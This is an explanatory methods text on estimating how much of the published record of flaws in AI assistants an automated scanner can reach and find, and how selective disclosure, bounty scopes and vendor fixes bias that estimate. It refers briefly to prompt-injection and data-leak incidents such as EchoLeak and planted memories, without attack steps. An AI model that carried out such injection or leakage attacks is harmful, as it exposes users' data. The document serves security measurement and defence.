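*Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* (Khalil, 2018), a thesis on open-source web scanners, again separates "point-and-shoot" use, in which the scanner gets only the site's root address, from another way of using the tools. A default AI scan differs from one that somebody has prepared in essentially the same way.

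### Running the scanner on rebuilt flaws

The most direct way to measure *T* and *G* is to install old, vulnerable versions of the software and scan them. For each flaw in a random sample of those the run should be able to reach, a tester would:

1. Install the vulnerable version and carry out the published attack by hand. If it doesn't work, the copy is faulty and the scan would be pointless.
2. Run the scanner exactly as defined, while logging what reaches the vulnerable component and whether the harmful effect occurs.
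3. Compare those logs with the scanner's report, so that a flaw it triggered but didn't report counts against *G* and not *T*.
4. Restore the original state and repeat the scan. Doupé and colleagues ran WackoPicko in a virtual machine for this purpose, so every scan began with the same users and pictures.
5. Scan the repaired version as well. A finding that appears on both versions probably concerns something else.

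The sample should include some flaws that the coder marked as unreachable. If the scanner finds one of them, either the requirement profile or the capability profile is wrong.

Doupé and colleagues considered using an old application with known flaws but decided against it. They wanted to control how hard the pages were to find, and without a complete list of flaws they couldn't have established how many the scanners missed. The lack of a complete list matters less for a coverage estimate, because its denominator is a list of known flaws.

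Planted flaws can overstate how well a tool detects real ones. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) explains that artificial bugs are relatively easy to spot because they usually change a single instruction. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) describes an evaluation on CVE records from 27 projects, in which tools that had done well on artificial bugs missed a high percentage of real ones. An imitation of a hosted assistant, built because the vulnerable original no longer exists, is likely to introduce the same bias.

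Rebuilding real flaws introduces a milder form of the same bias, because the flaws that are easiest to rebuild may also be the easiest to scan. Figures from He and colleagues suggest that automated attempts to reproduce CVEs fail about half the time. Results from installable software also shouldn't be used to estimate coverage for hosted assistants, so each estimate needs to name its product type.

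### A model sentence

In the invented example, testers rebuild all six reachable flaws and the scanner finds three. If it would have found none of the nine unclear ones, coverage is 3/60. If it would have found them all, coverage is 12/60. The result could be reported like this:

The sample contains 60 flaws in open-source agent frameworks that became public between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. The May 2025 version of the scanner, run with default tests, one account, 20 attempts per prompt and its built-in judge, could reach 6 of these flaws and found 3 on rebuilt copies. Another 9 write-ups were too unclear to classify. Coverage of the 60 flaws is therefore between 5%, if the scanner would find none of those 9, and 20%, if it would find all of them. For similar published flaws, the estimated range is 2% to 32%. There is no estimate for unpublished flaws.

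## How does selective publication distort the estimate?

Selective publication distorts a coverage estimate when flaws that a scanner can reach are more or less likely to become public than flaws it can't. Suppose a group of AI products contains 200 flaws, and a scanner can reach 40 of them, or 20%. If half of each kind become public, a coder sees 20 reachable flaws out of 100, and the share is still 20%. If only a quarter of the reachable flaws become public but half of the others do, the coder sees 10 out of 90, or 11%, and the scanner looks worse than it is. If the two rates are swapped, the coder sees 20 out of 60, or 33%, and the scanner looks better than it is.

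A real flaw enters the sample only if somebody discovers it, decides to report it, perhaps persuades a vendor to accept it, and publishes an account that a coder then finds. Researchers have measured some of the losses at these steps, but nobody seems to have measured whether they are greater for flaws that scanners can reach. The directions of bias given below are therefore mostly conjecture.

### Four kinds of bias

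Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Security Foundation each helped to maintain a large vulnerability database, and both were tired of seeing people draw bad statistics from them. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, describe four kinds of bias:

- *Selection bias* comes from what researchers choose to examine and how they test it, and from which sources a database's staff follow.
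- *Publication bias* comes from how much of the research becomes public, which can be anything from nothing to full technical detail.
- *Abstraction bias* comes from how people divide flaws up. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives them ten.
- *Measurement bias* comes from errors in analysing a flaw, such as overestimating its severity.

The coding unit is meant to address abstraction bias, and a second coder helps reduce measurement bias. Careful coding can't correct the other two biases, because the coder never sees the missing flaws.

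In one of their examples, a single researcher with a crude but effective method for finding symlink flaws caused a significant spike in the ten-year record of such flaws in August 2008. (A symlink is a file that points to another file.) Someone who saw only the yearly totals might have concluded that programmers had become careless about symlinks.

Johann Rehberger has a similar influence on the record of AI flaws. He accounts for 12 of the 36 incidents that Brodt and colleagues collected and three of the eight attacks coded above. His three are the only ones with the tenant code *default*. The other five all need *seeded data*, so without his work a reader might think that every attack on an AI assistant requires a prepared account.

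The direction of this bias depends on who finds the flaws. Someone who types prompts into chat windows adds flaws that a scanner can probably reach, while a specialist in enterprise connectors adds flaws that it can't. A coder can check how much one person affects the estimate by recalculating it without their write-ups.

### Flaws that nobody has the means to find

Some flaws probably stay undiscovered because looking for them is expensive or tedious. An independent researcher may not want to pay for a premium licence just to look for flaws. Some combinations of settings exist in few tenants, so few people test them. If an attack takes effect only when a monthly report runs, the researcher has to plant the instruction, wait, and remember to check.

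An endpoint scanner with one new account can't reach these flaws either. Because they are missing from the record, they aren't counted in the denominator, so the estimate overstates the share of flaws the scanner can reach. Nobody has measured this effect, and doing so would be hard because the flaws are unknown.

The eight coded attacks fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Six need only one account, and seven take effect after one request. That could mean finders prefer attacks that are easy to test, or that such attacks are common. The finder's preference did matter in at least one case, because Paul deliberately looked for an attack on Claude that worked with an ordinary set-up. Such an attack is more alarming because it threatens ordinary users, but Paul's choice also makes the lack of a *feature* code in that case weak evidence of how often flaws depend on a feature.

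### Vendors with nowhere to send a report

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws from outsiders. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. For each vendor, they looked for a disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, in search results, and in security.txt files, which website owners use to publish contact details for security reports. They then checked the vendor's own website.

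The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Two of these vendors may have shut down, and the researchers may have missed a few channels, although someone trying to report a vulnerability would presumably have had the same trouble finding them. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had a formal policy without payment. Another 21 vendors gave only a contact address or something similar.

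Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text from those policies into 422 passages. Two of them separately coded a random 100 passages and reached a kappa of 0.816, after which one author coded the rest. They also sorted all 264 vendors into three groups:

- *Proactive* vendors (46) tell finders how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 include AI products or flaws in an ordinary policy, and eight direct AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
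- *Silent* vendors (115) have a policy or contact that doesn't mention AI. They may still accept AI flaws. Cursor was in this group, although it had already patched a prompt injection that could run code through its agent. For 49 of these vendors, the bounty platform's own form offers categories for AI flaws.
- *Restrictive* vendors (103) are the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

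The last group combines companies that have made a decision about AI flaws with start-ups that may never have thought about them. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, not 48.

The study measured how often vendors lack a reporting channel, but not how many reports go unpublished. A finder can publish without the vendor's help, and may do so sooner if there is nobody to negotiate with, but may also fear a lawsuit. About two thirds of the policies that mention AI promise some legal protection to researchers, compared with 18% of the other policies, and a vendor without a policy has made no such promise.

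Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, compared with 8% of companies that provide models. Model providers usually sell an interface that a scanner can connect to. If their flaws become public more easily, the public record will over-represent products that are easy to scan, which may make scanners look better. This inference is weak, because a scanner can connect to Claude and still have no way to reach the flaw that Paul found.

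### What bounty programmes accept

Finders have less reason to look for flaws that a vendor won't accept. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies explicitly included or excluded each type of AI flaw. These are some of the results:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
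| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as flaws that let one customer read another's data. They are much less willing to accept jailbreaks, which endpoint scanners test for by default.

Google said it rejects jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". In the codebook's terms, the attacker's position is *user*, the only position a simple scanner has. A programme that rejects everything confined to the user's own session will therefore reject much of what such a scanner can find. If those findings then go unpublished, the scanner looks worse.

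However, this matters only if the population includes jailbreaks that merely produce forbidden text. If it includes every jailbreak, the effect could be large.

Five vendors excluded AI flaws that can't be reproduced reliably, which probably makes scanners look better. A flaw that works one time in fifty is hard for a finder to demonstrate and hard for a scanner to trigger in a few attempts. If such flaws never become public, the published flaws will be easier to trigger than average, and *T*, the share of reached flaws that the run triggers, will be too high. Other vendors excluded flaws because the model was behaving as expected (seven), because the finder hadn't shown enough impact (eight) or because the risk was low (four). These rules could remove both flaws that are easy to trigger and flaws that are hard to trigger.

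Finders sometimes publish flaws that vendors have rejected. PromptArmor published after Slack called its evidence insufficient, and Rehberger published after OpenAI closed his report of planted memories as a safety issue. Bounties don't clearly push finders toward or away from AI flaws. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price structure as for other flaws, nine mostly paid more and four paid less.

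The study covers policies only up to August 2025, and vendors revise them often. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors since 2018. In the policy they examined, OpenAI argued that model problems don't suit bug bounties because nobody can fix them directly, but OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of third-party prompt injection. A coder should record the scope that applied when the finder reported each flaw, which may be quite different from today's.

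Two of the vendors that encourage AI reports also have rules for finders who use AI themselves, and one rule requires them to disclose that AI helped create the report. This disclosure would help a coder because AI-assisted discovery could change the mix of flaws in the 2026 record. The agents that He and colleagues describe reproduce known flaws in software they can install and run. If agents that search for new flaws have the same limits, they will add many flaws that need a local copy but no tenant, and scanners will look better. Agents that can operate a browser and an email account might instead find long attack chains that no ordinary scanner can reach. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, a coder can't tell whether AI assistance raises or lowers the estimate.

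### Fixes that nobody writes up

Suppose Marlow's vendor scans each new version before release. The scanner finds that a typed prompt can extract another user's notes, and an engineer fixes the fault that afternoon. No customer was affected, so nobody outside the company hears about it.

If this happens often, it makes scanners look worse. The missing flaws are ones that a scanner reached, triggered and recognised, so leaving them out lowers the apparent rates of triggering and recognising flaws as well as the share within reach. In the invented set of 200 flaws, suppose the scanner would find 30 of the 40 it can reach. If every vendor runs it before release and fixes what it finds, none of those 30 will appear in a write-up. The scanner will then score 0% on the published record, although it found 15% of all 200 flaws.

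This also makes it harder to argue that an older scanner version is the fairest one to test. Vendors could have run that version before release, so the published flaws may be the ones it missed.

There is little direct evidence of how often vendors quietly fix flaws that scans find. In two of the eight coded cases, the attacks on Claude and GitHub Copilot, the vendor told the finder that it already knew about the problem. A simple scan couldn't have found either one, so vendors' lists of unpublished flaws must include some demanding attacks as well.

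Cloud vendors have even less need to publish, and they may not request a CVE ID for a fix that customers don't have to install. (EchoLeak, a flaw in the cloud product Microsoft 365 Copilot, did get one.) Flaws in hosted assistants often require accounts, tenant settings or a particular client. If a coder relies on CVE records, the cloud flaws left out are therefore likely to be mainly ones that scanners can't reach, which makes scanners look better. A quiet fix can push the estimate either way, depending on the flaw.

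Confidentiality has a similar effect. Ten of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' study ran private bounty programmes, in which only invited researchers could see the scope. The study doesn't cover what those researchers found or whether they could publish it. A vendor might well give them premium accounts and a prepared tenant, in which case the unpublished flaws would be harder for a scanner to reach than the published ones.

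Finders may also keep flaws secret for their own benefit. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher who published many flaws in industrial control systems, then stopped disclosing the details because they gave his new business a competitive advantage. Companies that sell AI security testing could have the same incentive, especially for flaws that their competitors' tools miss.

Perhaps more often, such companies have a reason to publish. Four of the eight coded attacks come from security firms (PromptArmor, Aim Labs, Noma Security and Varonis). A novel attack with several stages and a memorable name can attract press coverage and customers. A typed prompt that anyone could have found with a free scanner is much less impressive. If firms choose what to write up on this basis, published attacks will be more elaborate than the firms' findings as a whole, and scanners will look worse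 than they are. This is a plausible guess, but testing it would require the firms' unpublished findings.

### Which write-ups reach the sample

Even a published flaw can be missing from the coder's sample. Christey and Martin point out that no vulnerability database comes close to following every public source. Staff have limited time and may struggle with advisories in other languages. They may also leave out a disclosure because they think it is wrong or because it fails their unpublished criteria.

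The coder's choice of source can bias the estimate in either direction. CVE records and GitHub advisories over-represent installable software, which tends to have easier reproduction requirements. Press reports over-represent striking attacks on well-known assistants, which tend to have harder ones. A set of prominent incidents, such as the 36 that Brodt and colleagues collected, probably also over-represents attacks with harder requirements. Two coders could apply the same codebook perfectly and still get different estimates because one started from a database and the other from the news.

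### Where votes and incidents disagree

The public record can differ from what practitioners worry about, and a comparison by the security organisation OWASP gives some idea of how much. Earlier editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications relied on expert judgement. For the latest edition, OWASP also tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026).

According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote still carries three quarters of the weight in the final ranking because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people.

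Prompt injection came first in the vote and kept first place in the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on the number of incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation had the list's widest gap between the two rankings, near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. This category, which covers false or misleading output that people or other systems then act on, moved from ninth place to seventh.

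The vote and the incidents matched on sensitive information disclosure, in second place, and excessive agency, in third. Excessive agency means that an assistant has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Invicti calls sensitive information disclosure the one case of full agreement, but in OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity calls excessive agency the clearest match.

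OWASP calls the low count for prompt injection a "defense effect". Defenders work hard, it argues, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). This resembles the argument about routine scans and may be right, but the count alone can't establish it. The count would also be low if prompt injection caused less trouble than practitioners think, or if cloud vendors fixed it without creating a record.

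Classification is another possible cause. EchoLeak begins with a prompt injection and ends with the disclosure of sensitive information. It also depends on a browser automatically loading an image, which the 2026 list covers under improper output handling. If the classifiers gave each incident only one category, they could have put an attack like EchoLeak in any of the three.

The high count for misinformation may partly reflect where the incidents came from. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They warn that the database relies heavily on media reports and public submissions, which may over-represent misinformation because it is easy to notice and politically newsworthy. Misinformation and a category for discrimination and toxic content together made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems.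 OWASP's harm database could have a similar slant.

The OWASP comparison is evidence of a large gap, but it doesn't show whether the gap raises or lowers the estimate of scanner coverage. The missing prompt injections make scanners look worse if most are typed attacks that vendors caught with scanners, and better if most are indirect attacks on hosted assistants. Many of the misinformation incidents wouldn't count toward the estimate, because they have no security effect.

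### The direction of each bias

In this table, "higher" means the bias makes a scanner's coverage look better than it is, and "lower" means it makes coverage look worse. "Measured" applies only to the figure beside it, and all the directions are conjectures.

| Bias | Apparent coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few people look for flaws that need costly licences, rare settings or long waits | Higher | Conjecture; Paul's preference for a simple set-up is one example |
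| A few finders produce much of the record | Either, depending on their methods | Measured: one person accounts for 12 of 36 incidents |
| Some vendors have no disclosure channel | Probably higher | Measured: 96 of 264 vendors; nobody counted the lost reports |
| Bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks | Lower, if the population includes them | Measured: eight exclusions and three inclusions; effect on publication unknown |
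| Bounty programmes exclude unreliable attacks | Higher | Measured: five vendors; effect on publication unknown |
| AI tools help people to find flaws | Unclear | Conjecture |
| Vendors fix scan findings without a write-up | Lower | Conjecture; OWASP's "defense effect" is a similar argument |
| Cloud vendors fix flaws without a CVE ID | Higher, in samples from databases | Conjecture |
| Private programmes and businesses keep flaws confidential | Probably higher | Measured: ten vendors with private programmes; their findings are unknown |
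| Security firms prefer to publish novel attacks | Lower | Conjecture |
| The coder samples from press reports or prominent incidents | Lower | Conjecture |
| Prompt injection is scarce in incident data | Unclear | Measured: first in OWASP's vote, outside the top ten by incidents; cause unknown |

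## Can the estimate be corrected for unpublished flaws?

The estimate can be corrected only if we know how strongly publication favours one kind of flaw over the other. The correction is then a line of algebra. Nobody seems to have measured this bias for AI products, so for now the corrected estimate is a wide range.

### The publication ratio

The publication ratio, *r*, is the publication rate of flaws a scanner can reach divided by the rate for flaws it can't reach. At *r* = 2, a reachable flaw is twice as likely to become public as an unreachable one.

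Let *c* be the reachable share among all flaws and *o* the reachable share among published ones. Suppose that *N* flaws exist and that a fraction *b* of the unreachable ones become public. A fraction *rb* of the reachable ones then become public too. The record contains *Ncrb* reachable flaws and *N*(1 − *c*)*b* unreachable ones, so the coder observes

o = cr / (cr + 1 − c)

*N* and *b* cancel out, so the coder doesn't need to know how many flaws exist or how many are public. Solving for *c* gives

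c = o / (o + r(1 − o))

In the earlier example of 200 flaws, a quarter of the reachable flaws and half of the others became public. That makes *r* = 1/2 and *o* = 10/90, and the formula returns the true share of 20%.

Medical statisticians use the same idea. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) considers clinical studies in which favourable results are three times as likely to be published as other results. To correct for this, an analyst would give each study without a favourable result three times the weight.

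The table applies the formula to the recount of 36 incidents, five of which began with direct user input. Here *r* compares those five with all the others. The last column repeats the calculation for both ends of the 95% interval.

| *r* | Corrected share | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% to 12% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% to 17% |
| 1 | 14% | 6% to 29% |
| 1/2 | 24% | 11% to 45% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 16% to 55% |
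| 1/6 | 49% | 28% to 71% |

These figures are still ceilings, because the recount covers only the attacker's position.

The formula corrects only the reach part of the coverage estimate, but unpublished flaws may also be easier or harder to trigger and recognise than published ones. To correct coverage directly, the coder can set *o* to the share of flaws the scanner finds, and redefine *r* as the publication rate of those flaws divided by the publication rate of the flaws it misses.

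### Why more write-ups don't help

Suppose *r* is 1/2 for the recount, so the true share is 24%. The 36 rows give 14%, with an interval of 6% to 29%, which includes the true share. If a coder collected 3,600 incidents with the same bias and again found 14%, the interval would shrink to between 12.8% and 15.1% and exclude the true share. The estimate would be just as wrong but look far more certain. Its error would grow from 1.8 standard errors to 18. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a US election poll, also derives that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

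This has happened with real surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey estimated the national rate less accurately than a random sample of ten people would have. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, did much better, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

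*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) defends the Facebook survey as performing well for its intended goals. It argues that the framework behind the criticism suits only one goal, estimating a figure for a whole population, and doesn't account for measurement error. A coverage estimate is a figure for a whole population, so the defence doesn't help a coder much. The point about measurement error does apply, since wrong codes add their own error.

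A biased record can also mislead about trends. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. In the recount, direct user input accounts for a third of the rows from 2023 and 2024 and none of the later ones. Attackers may have changed their methods, but a fall in *r* would produce the same pattern. That could happen if finders stopped writing up typed attacks because they no longer impressed people.

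### Weighting by product or finder

Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents, and a coder could do the same with product types. Suppose 100 write-ups cover 80 flaws in installable software, of which 16 are reachable, and 20 flaws in hosted assistants, of which one is reachable. The raw reachable share is 17%. If all flaws, published and unpublished, are split evenly between the two types, the weighted share is half of 20% plus half of 5%, or 12.5%.

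The even split needs a basis. A market survey could count products or users, but setting the weights requires the number of flaws in each type, including unpublished ones.

Weighting also assumes that published and unpublished flaws of the same product type are equally reachable. If bounty programmes reject typed jailbreaks for every type of product, each group in the sample will contain too few of them, and changing the groups' weights won't correct that. The Census Bureau's survey had this kind of problem. Bradley and colleagues show that its sample, weighted for education and race among other things, closely matched the population on education, but its estimate was still 14 points off.

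Weighting every finder equally, so that Johann Rehberger's 12 incidents count as one, is harder to justify. The estimate would then describe what an average finder publishes rather than the average flaw.

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of flaw that never becomes public, because the record contains no cases to weight. This would happen if vendors quietly fixed everything their scanners found before release. None of the 21 incidents from 2025 and 2026 began with direct user input, so *o* = 0 and the formula gives a corrected share of zero for any *r* above zero. The coder can instead use the upper end of the interval, 15.5%, which the formula corrects to 35% when *r* = 1/3.

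### Choosing and reporting a range

Guessing *r* directly is difficult, but a coder can estimate a ratio for each step towards publication and multiply the ratios. Suppose reachable flaws are twice as likely to be discovered, half as likely to be accepted and two thirds as likely to be written up after that. Then *r* = 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, and the recount's 14% becomes 19%.

These ratios are invented, and small uncertainties in each compound quickly. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, *r* could be anywhere from 1/12 to 16/3, and the corrected share anywhere from 3% to 66%. A coder who reports only the 19% would be hiding that range.

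It is often clearer to work backwards from a claim and find the value of *r* at which it fails. For a claim that the true share is below some threshold *t*, that value is

r = [o / (1 − o)] × [(1 − t) / t]

The claim that direct input accounts for less than half of all flaws fails only if *r* is below about 0.16, meaning that these flaws are less than a sixth as likely to become public as the others. The claim that it accounts for less than a quarter fails at about 0.48. The first claim could survive quite severe selective publication, while the second is fragile. (Both calculations ignore sampling error.)

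*Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) reports results in a similar way for studies of troponin, a blood marker, as a test for acute pulmonary embolism. The test's worst-case accuracy stayed better than chance if at least half of all studies had been published, but fell below chance if only a tenth had.

Mathur assumes the worst case, in which favourable studies are almost infinitely more likely to be published than others. The analyst then averages only the other studies, and the result can still be informative. In a sample of meta-analyses from several disciplines, 66% of these worst-case estimates were in the same direction as the original result. This method doesn't work for a coverage estimate, because removing all the reachable flaws always gives a share of 0% and removing all the unreachable ones always gives 100%.

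The coder therefore has to choose a less extreme range. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) identifies the analyst's choice of weights as the weakness of this approach and proposes deriving the most severe scenario from the published results. That method was designed for statistical studies and has no obvious equivalent for vulnerability write-ups. The coder should at least set the range before calculating *o* and give a reason for each end.

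### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by tagging and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is tagged. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists. Suppose one group of researchers lists 40 flaws and another lists 30, with six on both lists. The first group found 6/30, or 20%, of the second group's flaws. If the groups worked independently, the first group probably found about 20% of all flaws, so the total is about 40/0.2 = 200.

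The lists contain 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different flaws, which leaves 136 that neither group found. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* calculates the missing cases directly, by multiplying the number only on one list by the number only on the other and dividing by the number on both. Here, that gives 34 × 24 / 6 = 136. The study, which estimated unreported deaths from official and church records, first combined two official sources that depended heavily on each other. A coder should likewise treat a press report and the blog post it is based on as one source.

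Security researchers read the same blogs, attend the same conferences and test the same popular assistants, so they tend to find the same flaws. Their lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the method underestimate the total. Suppose 200 flaws exist, but both groups have spent the year looking for ways to leak data through images. Their lists of 40 and 30 flaws might share 12 instead of six, and the estimate would fall to 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

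Other habits have the opposite effect because they reduce the overlap. Once somebody publishes a flaw in a hosted assistant, the vendor usually fixes it, so others can no longer find it in the live product. A researcher who had already found it independently may see no point in publishing it too. If the overlap drops to three, the estimate rises to 400. For public write-ups, it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

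Differences in difficulty also matter. Suppose the same two lists divide like this:

| | On the first list | On the second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable flaws | 10 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Unreachable flaws | 30 | 22 | 2 | 330 |
| All flaws together | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 |

Counting the two kinds of flaws separately gives a total of 350, while counting them together gives 200. Easy flaws appear on both lists, which makes the record look more complete than it is.

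The separate totals also give an estimate of *r*. The groups found 14 of an estimated 20 reachable flaws (70%) and 50 of an estimated 330 unreachable ones (15%), so *r* is about 4.6. Reachable flaws make up 22% of the 64 listed, but the corrected share is only 20/350, or 6%. However, the unreachable total is based on only two shared flaws. With three, it would be 220, and with one, it would be 660.

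*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares registers of deaths at work, quotes a warning that independence and equal chances of capture can't be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because analysts need an additional source to check whether the others depend on each other. A third list of AI flaws would help, but it might not reveal a trend that all three groups follow.

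*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) rejects the method for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the samples aren't independent. The rules for a coding unit help with the first problem but don't make the samples independent.

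Spring also argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. He shows that no general method can list every vulnerable state of a program, and that even a modest computer has too many states to check. This is a good reason to interpret a total like 200 as only the number of flaws that researchers like these could have found, though it doesn't prove that any one product has endless flaws.

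### Software testing as species discovery

Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, also borrowed from ecology, but his method needs only one sample. In Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, each input that a fuzzer generates is treated like an animal caught in a forest. The input's species is what the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code. Species seen only once, called singletons, say the most about those still unseen. If *f₁* is the number of singletons and *n* the number of inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new species is about

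U = f₁ / n

This is the Good-Turing estimator. A related formula by Anne Chao estimates the total number of species as *S* + *f₁*²/(2*f₂*), where *S* is the number seen so far and *f₂* is the number seen exactly twice.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. The estimated total was 4,944 + 447²/140, or roughly 6,370 paths, of which the fuzzer had found about 78%. After 24 hours, the estimated share found had risen to 98%.

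The 24-hour figures imply a total of about 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The estimate of "98% complete" was therefore slightly optimistic, though this doesn't discredit the method. One possible cause is that this fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, while the formulas assume that the chance of finding each path stays roughly constant.

Böhme shows that, because the week of fuzzing produced no crashes, the chance of a new path is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) explains that this guarantee covers only errors that the testing software can recognise and only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't imitate a low battery, the estimate doesn't cover that flaw.

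The same limits apply to an AI scanner. If a scan of Marlow turns up hardly any new behaviour towards the end, more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to reveal much, but the estimate still doesn't cover attacks by email.

The method doesn't work on a list of write-ups either. A curated list has one entry per flaw, so every flaw is a singleton and the formula gives *U* = 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same estimator to software users and also require a record of each encounter. The result, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the bound averaged 29.3% against a true value of 27.7%, but it was too low in 47% of the samples.

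### Rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox

Browser makers keep records of flaws that are reported more than once. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, collected security reports from the public issue trackers of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. The Chromium data, from 2008 to 2022, contain 21,453 original reports and 3,905 duplicates. The Firefox data, from 2012 to 2022, contain 4,804 originals and 1,262 duplicates.

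The researchers counted a duplicate as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person. They removed repeat reports by the same finder and Firefox reports that Mozilla had reopened under a new number. They also separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary people use, from flaws in development releases, which mostly testers use.

| | Rediscovered at least once | External reporters | Mean days to patch |
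|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 285 | 103 |

Rediscovery rates depend on how many people are looking and how long a flaw stays open. Flaws in Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many external reporters as flaws in its development releases, and nearly seven times as long to be found again, but their rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, probably because testers have already removed many of the easy ones.

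Rediscoveries also cluster in the first few days after a report and then continue at a low rate for a long time. The researchers infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for years. Capture-recapture assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so these results suggest it would underestimate the total.

Rediscovery rates also differed significantly between types of flaw. In Chromium, permission problems were the most likely to be found again. If flaws that can be reproduced with typed prompts are likewise the most likely to be found again in AI assistants, *r* could be well above 1 at the discovery stage. But browsers are a poor guide to the size of any such effect, since anyone can download one and read its source code.

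### Private records that could narrow the range

Estimating *r* requires a list of flaws that includes unpublished ones. Suppose a security firm codes 150 findings from its private tests of AI products. Five of the 50 reachable flaws later became public, as did 20 of the 100 unreachable ones. The estimate of *r* is 10% divided by 20%, or 1/2. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.25, which puts the recount's corrected share between 11% and 45%. Ten times as many findings in the same proportions would narrow that range to between 19% and 30%, because they add data about which flaws get published.

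Such a firm would only need to release those four counts, without naming a client or describing a flaw. But its findings would have their own bias. Spring notes that penetration testers often work within constraints or fixed starting conditions. A client might supply a prepared tenant and rule out attacks by email, or hire the firm for two days and get mostly flaws that a scanner could have found. Confidentiality agreements might also keep nearly all the findings secret, and the ratio would then reflect the firm's contracts more than the wider record.

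Bounty programmes' triage records include rejected and duplicate reports, so they could show how often vendors reject reachable flaws. But they leave out any flaws that finders didn't submit because the rules excluded them. Duplicates are probably undercounted too, since programmes typically don't pay for them. Bounty hunters also find different kinds of flaws from those other people find. In both browsers, external reports differed significantly from internal ones in the type of flaw and the part of the browser affected.

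A vendor's log of fixes would add the flaws that its own staff and scanners found. There could be many of these, because about half of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox reports were internal. But a vendor that scans every release will record many reachable flaws, and its log can't include hosted-assistant attacks that nobody on its staff thought to try. Engineers may also fix a security flaw without labelling it as one.

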